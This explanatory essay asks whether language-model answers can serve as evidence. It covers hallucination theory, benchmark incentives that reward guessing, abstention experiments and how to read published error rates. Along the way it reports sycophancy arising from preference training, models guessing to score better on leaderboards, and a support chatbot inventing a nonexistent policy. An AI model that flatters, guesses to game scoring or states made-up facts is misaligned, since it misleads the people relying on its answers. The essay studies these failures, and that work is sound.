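# Whether AI-generated text can be trusted as evidence of facts

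## What a language model's answer is, and what would make it evidence

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict the next piece of a text, and then train further to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The survey also reports that most experts agree these systems cannot yet avoid false statements with very high reliability.

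Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question gets a well-written answer that may be true or false. Whether the answer is evidence of anything, and how strong that evidence is, depends on the process that produced the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

The software first splits the question into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to", for which the model returns a ranked list of possible next words, each with its probability. The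 software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, over and over until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Each *w* is a token, and the upright bar means "given".

The software can always pick the top-ranked token, or it can draw at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In an example Stephen Wolfram ran on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, random draws produced better prose than always picking the top word. But they also mean that the same question can produce different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib.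 Under identical instructions, it sometimes outputs KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is equally fluent but wrong.

The probabilities come from pretraining. As Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the model predicts a hidden token in a real text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and uses the error to adjust the model's many internal numbers. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. No step checks whether a sentence is true. The model's answers are right as often as they are because much of what people write is true, and a model can learn from text the knowledge that people can put into words.

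Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not it generates text one word at a time. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, in reply to the view that this method causes the errors.

A model fresh from pretraining does little but continue texts. Developers then post-train it to answer, first on example data for the task and then by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. How they judge the outputs affects how far the model's answers can serve as evidence. In mathematics and computer code, a program can check whether a result is correct, so the reward depends on being right. Where people judge the outputs instead, the reward depends on what they like. People like agreement, so this training also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever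 the user says or seems to want.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates how this can help with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps answered "a sugar cube" and then explained how each line fitted, saying for example that the cube looks dark once it is in the coffee and sits in a high cupboard. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean, the correct answer. But the wrong answer also came with an explanation for every line of the riddle, so a reader could not have chosen between the two answers by checking whether each had an explanation.

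With web search, a language model can also draw on pages it retrieves. In ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface and web access, the text of a retrieved page joins the tokens from which the model writes. This lets an answer cover events after the model's training data ends. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a model can still misread the page, so tools shift the problem of verification without removing it. That shift can still help the reader a lot, because anyone can open a link and look for the sentence that supports a claim, while a claim drawn only from the model's internal numbers has no source to check.

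### Why good prose used to be a sign of knowledge

A text is fluent if it is well formed and easy to read, whether or not it is true. Before language models, readers had some reason to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, because it is hard to write precisely about kidney disease or maritime law without having studied it. Economists call such a sign a costly signal. The idea goes back to Michael Spence in 1973, and *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) applies it to job applications, where a letter written for one particular job took time and so was evidence about the applicant. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) describes costly signals as hard to fake, open to verification and a sacrifice for the sender. Generative AI undermines all three properties, and readers have no reliable way to tell how much of a message a machine wrote.

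The signal was never perfect, because some frauds write fluently, but there is now some evidence that it has weakened. In April 2023 the labour platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines about 5 million letters from before and after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%, while the correlation between the worker's reputation score on the platform and employer contact rose by 22%. These figures measure employers' behaviour rather than the letters' reliability, and the release of GPT-4 a month before the tool may have affected them. Still, experienced employers, who knew the pool of applicants, reduced their reliance on the letters the most, as one would expect if the letters had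 become less informative.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and sorted the recent ones by whether the wording of the abstract pointed to help from a model. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if the abstract showed no sign of a model's help, but less likely if it did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The detection is imperfect, the study cannot establish cause, and its data end in June 2024, before today's reasoning models. The results suggest that editors can no longer treat elaborate prose as a sign of good work, though they don't show that it is now a sign of bad work in general.

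In both studies, a person at least chose to send the text. A chatbot's answer lacks even that backing, and its fluency is not evidence that it is accurate. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them almost completely. An isolated fact, such as a private person's birthday, follows no pattern and may appear once or never. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that pretraining leads to few grammatical errors and many factual ones. Mahowald and colleagues make a related distinction between formal competence, which is getting the language right, and functional competence, which is using language to reason and deal with the world. They found that models had close to human-level formal competence in English but uneven functional competence. People usually have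 both, so a reader who sees one assumes the other.

In November 2025 the same Kalai group asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said they stood for a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. None of the chatbots gave an abstention, which is an answer such as "I don't know" in place of a guess. Nothing in the style of the three answers distinguishes them from a correct expansion of another abbreviation.

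### When an answer is evidence

An answer is evidence for a claim if the model is more likely to produce that answer when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the answer is not evidence either way. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, more strongly the higher it is, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio is separate from the prior, the probability of the claim before the reader saw the answer. What the reader should believe afterwards depends on both.

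A source can therefore be very unreliable and still give evidence. Suppose a model names a stranger's birthday correctly one time in ten, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 364 days. Its answer is usually wrong, but it is about 40 times as likely to name a given day if that day is the birthday as if it is not. Its answer thus raises the probability that the named day is the birthday from 1 in 365 to 1 in 10.

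A source can, however, be fluent and provide no evidence at all. A model so sycophantic that it confirms any date the user proposes might add a graceful paragraph about the person's life, but it would have confirmed the date whether it was right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. Likewise, if a model writes equally well whether its claim is true or false, the quality of the writing has a ratio of about 1. The fact that the model made this claim and not another may still have a ratio well above 1, and only that fact deserves weight.

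The ratio's denominator is hard to estimate because it depends on what the model would have produced had the claim been false, which the reader can't learn from the answer itself. The reader has to estimate it mostly from how models perform on similar questions. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text, but hallucinate far more often about details that appear only once. A chatbot can state a capital and an obscure birthday in the same tone and at the same length, but its answer about the capital is much better evidence.

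A model's confidence could in principle make its answers usable as evidence if it were well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the claims are true. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain. Research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a chat window does not normally display the model's internal probabilities, so readers see only the prose, which Sharpton and colleagues argue contains no reliable signal for telling accurate output from invention.

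People have long trusted sources in two ways. They trust a witness because someone who claims to know has given their word and must answer for it. Philosophers call learning in this way testimony. People trust an instrument, such as a thermometer or a calculator, because of how it works and its record of being right. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that language models can't be trusted in the first way, because readers want contact with the mind behind the words and, as of 2025, a model's text has no such mind behind it. Even if that is correct, a model could still be trusted as an instrument, because that kind of trust doesn't require a mind.

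### Whether it is true, whether to believe it, and whether the model "knows"

Arguments about AI answers often go wrong because some people are asking whether an answer is true, while others are asking whether a reader is justified in believing it. Truth depends on the world, but justification depends on what the reader has to go on. Consider a reader who asks a model which mutation sotorasib targets and gets KRAS G12C. The answer is true, but she is right largely by luck if the same model would have printed G12D on the next attempt and she has nothing else to go on. Someone who copies the only misprinted figure in a careful reference work ends up with a false belief but has done nothing unreasonable.

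A third issue is whether the model itself knows the answer. Philosophers have traditionally started by defining knowledge as justified true belief, and under that definition a model without beliefs can't know anything. *Large Language Epistemology*, an essay on this question, doubts that models have beliefs of any substance, because they readily withdraw a statement when a user challenges it, where a person with real convictions would defend it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also back down under pressure from things they believe, and training that rewards agreement would make a model retract statements whether or not it believed them. The calibration results, however, suggest that something in the model tracks which claims are likely to be correct, though whether to call that belief is partly a choice of words.

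The reader does not have to settle whether the model knows anything. A textbook knows nothing, as the same essay points out, and students are right to rely on a good one because its authors knew the subject. A model's answer lacks that support, since the model blends the work of countless writers into statements that perhaps none of them made. Justification for believing the answer therefore has to come from the record of such models on such questions or from a check of the claim itself. A reader who has one of these can reasonably believe the answer even if the model knows nothing. If she has neither, learning that the right answer was present somewhere inside the model would not help her much, because she would still have only the text to go by.

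## Why well-written answers can be false, and which questions invite it

Kalai and colleagues open their 2026 paper in *Nature* with the example of three chatbots that invented a meaning for PGGB. A reliable human assistant would have declined to answer or asked where the user had come across the letters. They argue that pretraining leads to false answers even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that such answers survive later training because developers care about tests that reward guessing.

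Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't reliably prevent false answers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know". On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. The chatbots gave three different titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. Each title sounded like a computer science dissertation, but all three were wrong.

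### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Some false answers repeat false sentences from the training text. To find out whether there is another cause, Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text. They compare writing a text with judging whether a given text is valid. A model that writes only valid texts has in effect ruled out every invalid candidate, so writing only valid texts should be at least as hard as judging them.

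To make this exact, they take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts and errors. If the texts are statements of one person's birthday, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. In the judging test, half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then sets a minimum for the errors in the model's own writing:

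$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items it misjudges in the test. The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes a text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often such a text occurs in the source of the training text.

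The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging a text. If the model judges an error to be valid, it writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors. The model can also judge valid texts to be errors because it gives each of them a low probability. Together, those texts may still make up a large part of real writing, and a calibrated model writes low-probability texts about as often as they occur there. At most |V|/|E| of its output can be valid texts of this kind, so the other low-probability texts it writes must be errors.

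Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. That is correct for all the errors in the test and wrong for all the valid items, so the misjudgement rate is one half. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

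A model can avoid all errors, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating sentences from its training text. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a model writes a few texts far more often than they occur in real writing, which makes its δ large. But Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were not zero, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold up or down together. Pretraining that works well makes such adjustments, so δ should end up small. A small δ is a weaker form of calibration than the weather forecaster's, since δ compares totals at a single threshold.

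### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not determine how often a model will misjudge texts. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate this from the training text alone, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, a birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species she saw only once, can estimate that the chance her next bird will be from a species new to her is about 20%.

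The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that could come up are missing from it, and a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model could memorise the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how many others the training text lacks. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on a birthday it never saw. We can therefore treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, so no training method could have prepared the model for it.

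The full version of the theorem holds with at least 99% probability and subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, |E| at 364 wrong dates and N at 100 million, the minimum error rate is about 18% before subtracting δ. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the 20% figure applies to very large collections. The paper also describes a simple calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum, so no one could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

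Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not fix this, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model produces "I don't know" about as often as the training text contains it, and it still gives a date in the remaining cases.

The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which left out prompts and abstentions. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier version on simple word-sequence models and on language models that learned from examples in the prompt. They report that the predicted relationship between facts seen once, miscalibration and hallucination held. That supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show what share of facts appear only once in a commercial chatbot's training text, which outsiders generally can't inspect.

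### Why models learn grammar but not birthdays

Kalai and colleagues explain the difference with photographs of pets. Given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the two apart. If the labels instead gave each pet's birthday, no program could learn to predict birthdays for new photos, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Similarly, a language model can learn the rules for spelling and matching brackets and apply them to sentences it has never seen, but it can learn a birthday only if the date is in its training text.

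Models also make errors where a pattern exists but they represent it badly. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, which anyone who can spell the word can work out. Models process tokens, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, had a simpler version of this problem because they predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". It is therefore wrong at least half the time on such pairs, no matter how much text it was trained on.

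References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. The same reference often appears on an author's website, in a CV and in the bibliographies of other papers, so few references should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that poor representation may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is a conjecture, but it implies that a model may get a detail wrong even when the detail appears often on the web.

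### How tests reward guessing

Pretraining explains why a new model guesses. Developers then put a great deal of effort into post-training, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure can only gain by guessing. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

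OpenAI's own models illustrate the effect. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes three grades for the responses: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The older model o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. The older model would rank higher on a leaderboard based on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time when it answered, against 21% for o4-mini.

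Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply that contains made-up facts could score 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during post-training also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

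The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 \;-\; (1-p) \times L$$

which is above zero only if

$$p \;>\; \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a blank. If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes it worth answering. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so leaving the answer blank is better if the penalty is more than 1/364 of a point.

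No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up expansion of an abbreviation does little damage. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the penalty in the question. Like students who know the marking scheme, a model could then guess when a wrong answer would be harmless and decline to answer when one could do harm.

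### The experiment with four models

In February 2026 the group tested this idea on four frontier models with the SimpleQA questions. They first asked each question without mentioning any scoring. Then they added a safeguard. The model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and if they didn't, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know". The wrong-answer rates in this table are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

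| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, which most readers would welcome, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy leaderboard rank would leave the safeguard out of this model and the other three.

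The group then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. Abstaining earned partial credit, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, and the safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the gains were only one or two points. They came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so they don't show that the original safeguard stops reducing accuracy.

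Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. Telling a model the penalty for an error thus makes it more careful, but the models in this test still answered much too often.

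The experiment shows which version of a system each scoring rule favours, but not that developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards changed, which is the paper's practical claim. That claim is plausible because companies advertise their results on these tests. Some are already starting to penalise errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each one. But they acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in their questions, so good results on tests that do state one may not carry over to ordinary chats.

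### Are false answers inevitable?

The theorems in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* are narrower than the title suggests, because they concern pretrained models with a small calibration error, δ. Post-training can make δ large. The *Nature* paper argues that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should say "I don't know" much more often than people do in writing. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain, even though no model will ever answer every question correctly.

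Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this conclusion in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a response to the 2025 preprint. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. In their view, a transformer represents only statistical relations between tokens. Where the training text is thin, it produces whatever continues the pattern and has no internal signal that the facts are missing. Because it has to produce a next token, it can't choose between answering and holding back. If so, a better scoring system would change the style of the output but not remove the cause of hallucination.

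Pretraining does reward plausible continuations, and Kalai and colleagues agree that this leads to errors even before leaderboards have any effect. But a model that must always produce a token can still produce the tokens "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to do this, but object that it would only be following another pattern and could not tell when abstaining is appropriate.

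The results for GPT-5-mini count against that objection. When the group told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly all the SimpleQA questions. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Before that instruction, 43% of the answers it gave were right. If those answers stayed about as good, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right. The model had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Its choice of which questions to skip was far from perfect, but much better than chance.

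Ackermann and Emanuilov propose an alternative called a Licensing Oracle, a separate program that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any claim that fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. It can be very useful for drug interactions or company records, where someone maintains such a store. It can't verify a claim that nobody has entered, which includes much of what people ask chatbots about.

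*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that basic limits of LLMs and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring that rewards guesses increases it. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming either the architecture or the tests alone.

Another weakness of the theory is how it defines facts. *Innovation* (2026) observes that the original framework of Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. If that source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. The newer theorems let the analyst decide which texts are errors, but they assume that the training source contains no errors. They therefore set no minimum for how often a model repeats a popular misconception. A model can learn a myth that appears on thousands of pages as easily as it learns the name of a capital city, so frequent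 repetition in the training text protects against invented answers but not against common misconceptions.

Three of the four researchers, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, did the work at OpenAI, as the paper discloses. Vempala is at Georgia Tech and declares no competing interest. A company that sells language models has a reason to prefer the view that hallucination is a problem of incentives rather than an inherent defect of its product. This matters more for the claim that leaderboards make hallucinations persist, which rests largely on argument, than for the theorems and the experiment, since anyone can check the proofs and the group has published its code. Developers also decide which models to release, regardless of what the leaderboards reward.

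### Does a model register that it is guessing?

If a model internally distinguishes guesses from well-supported answers, a developer could in principle use that distinction to warn readers. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the distinction exists. Alexander compares a model to a pupil who has to write an essay on the cotton gin but knows nothing about it. The pupil could invent a date, an inventor and a historian to cite, and might be right one time in a million. Embarrassment usually stops people from doing this, but it doesn't stop a model, and over trillions of training examples even very unlikely guesses are sometimes right.

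Alexander bases his claim that models "know" they are guessing on research in which a model's internal activity during a hallucination resembled its activity during deception. He compares this to failing a lie detector test. His earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*, describes one line of such research, in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues look inside a model for a pattern that represents honesty. Alexander first wanted to call the false answers lies, but he dropped the word because a lie normally hides a better answer, and the model has none.

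Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised two good objections. One pointed out that brain activity also differs between true and false memories, even when the person is equally convinced of both, so an internal difference doesn't rule out complete sincerity. This reader preferred the term "confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories reported in good faith. Another corrected the account of training. In pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than committing to one guess, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

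The 2025 preprint cites 2022 research by Kadavath and colleagues that found signals in models' internal activity which help to predict whether an answer is accurate. The drug example in the previous section supports this, since a model that sometimes outputs G12C and sometimes G12D has spread its probability over both, and software can detect that. This evidence makes it hard to maintain the more sceptical claim in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that there is little reason to think a model's output is connected to any internal representation of the world.

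A signal can be present inside a model without controlling what the model writes. *LLM hallucinations*, a small project posted without peer review, proposes that competing processes inside a model push it towards answering and towards holding back. That would fit the *Nature* experiment, in which the four models abstained more when errors were penalised more heavily, but still not nearly enough. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a web page on AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, is more cautious about what happens inside a model, saying that training on text prediction somehow produced this tendency and that whether the machinery behind it amounts to any kind of motive is open to speculation.

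The evidence suggests that models often contain imperfect information about how likely an answer is to be right. Chat windows don't normally show this information, so a reader can learn more about whether an answer is right from the kind of question she asked.

### Questions that invite false answers

The causes above make some questions much riskier than others, however simple they look:

- Details that few people ever wrote down, such as a private person's birthday, a decision at a town meeting or a date from a single obituary. The model may never have seen the fact, no pattern lets it work the fact out, and there are many plausible wrong answers to choose from.

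- Facts that changed recently, such as who holds an office, what a product costs or what a rule requires. The training text may end before the change. Even if it doesn't, it may contain the old answer thousands of times and the new one only a few times, so the old answer remains the more probable continuation. A web search reduces this risk if the model finds a current page and reads it correctly.

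- Questions with a false premise, such as why a law was repealed when it is still in force. Text that follows a "why" question usually gives a reason, and a model that tends to agree with its user is unlikely to challenge the question. Something similar can happen when the user merely assumes that a reason exists. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* recounts how, in April 2025, a customer of the code editor Cursor asked why he got logged out whenever he switched laptops. The company's support chatbot cited a policy of one device per subscription, which did not exist.

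- Counts of letters, words or items in a text. The model works with tokens and doesn't see the letters separately, so it may produce a number that merely looks reasonable. If it writes and runs a short program to do the counting, the result no longer depends on that guess.

- Exact quotations, titles, page numbers and references. Many wordings would fit the context equally well, but only one is correct, and a model that has learned the general style of a scholar or a court can produce a convincing reference to a work that doesn't exist. Even if the work is real and well known, the model may combine its title with the wrong author or year, because it doesn't store references as complete records that it can look up.

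## How often the answers are wrong

Published error rates for language models range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who chose the test questions, whether the model could search the web or decline to answer, and what the graders counted as an error. To judge how far to trust an answer, a reader needs a rate from a test that resembles her own question, and she needs to know what the rate is a percentage of.

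The error rates come from benchmarks and audits. In a benchmark, testers give a model a fixed set of questions with known answers. In an audit, people question finished chatbots and judge the replies. Benchmarks are usually larger and easier to repeat, while audits are closer to what the public sees.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes the results. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped the ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.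 A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried them out on models from many companies to make sure that the final set was difficult. The models have no web access, so they must work from what they learned in training. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The results therefore show what happens near the limit of what a model has learned, not how often a chatbot is wrong about the things people usually ask.

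The benchmark has three main measures. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions. Then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the first 36 models tested.

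Someone who already has an answer on the screen needs a different figure, the reliability when answering. This is the share of answers given that are correct:

$$\text{reliability when answering} = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

This version leaves out partially correct answers, which the summary scores don't list separately. A reader can calculate it from any two of the three published measures.

### How to read a "hallucination rate"

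In April 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and an index of 20. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, was 86%.

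It is easy to take that figure to mean that 86% of what GPT-5.5 writes is false. But out of every 100 questions, the model answered about 94, of which 57 were right and 37 wrong:

$$\frac{57}{57+37} \approx 61\%$$

So about six in ten of its answers were correct. That is poor for a model told to answer only when confident, but much better than one or two in ten.

*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misdefines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, which were 46% of the total. The model answered 88% of those wrongly, or about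 41% of all questions. This matches the article's index of 13, since 54 minus 41 is 13.

A model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another without giving more reliable answers. In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81%. Haiku's accuracy across all questions was only 16%, against 39% for GPT-5, and when the models did answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined many more of the questions it could not answer, which spared its users a lot of false statements.

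The hallucination rate is most useful when a reader suspects that the model lacks the information to answer, as with a private person's birthday. It then gives a rough idea of how likely the model is to make up an answer instead of declining.

### The newest scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

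The first three rows of this table are from the original set, and the last two are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers and the reliability are calculated from the published scores, as are the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon and the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Reliability when answering |
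|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

The words in brackets are settings that control how much computation a model spends on an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in version 1.1, but about one in four of its answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly and declines to answer far more often, but only about one in fourteen of its answers is wrong. A reader who can easily check the answers may prefer Fable, because it gets more questions right. If she can't check them, Carbon is the safer choice.

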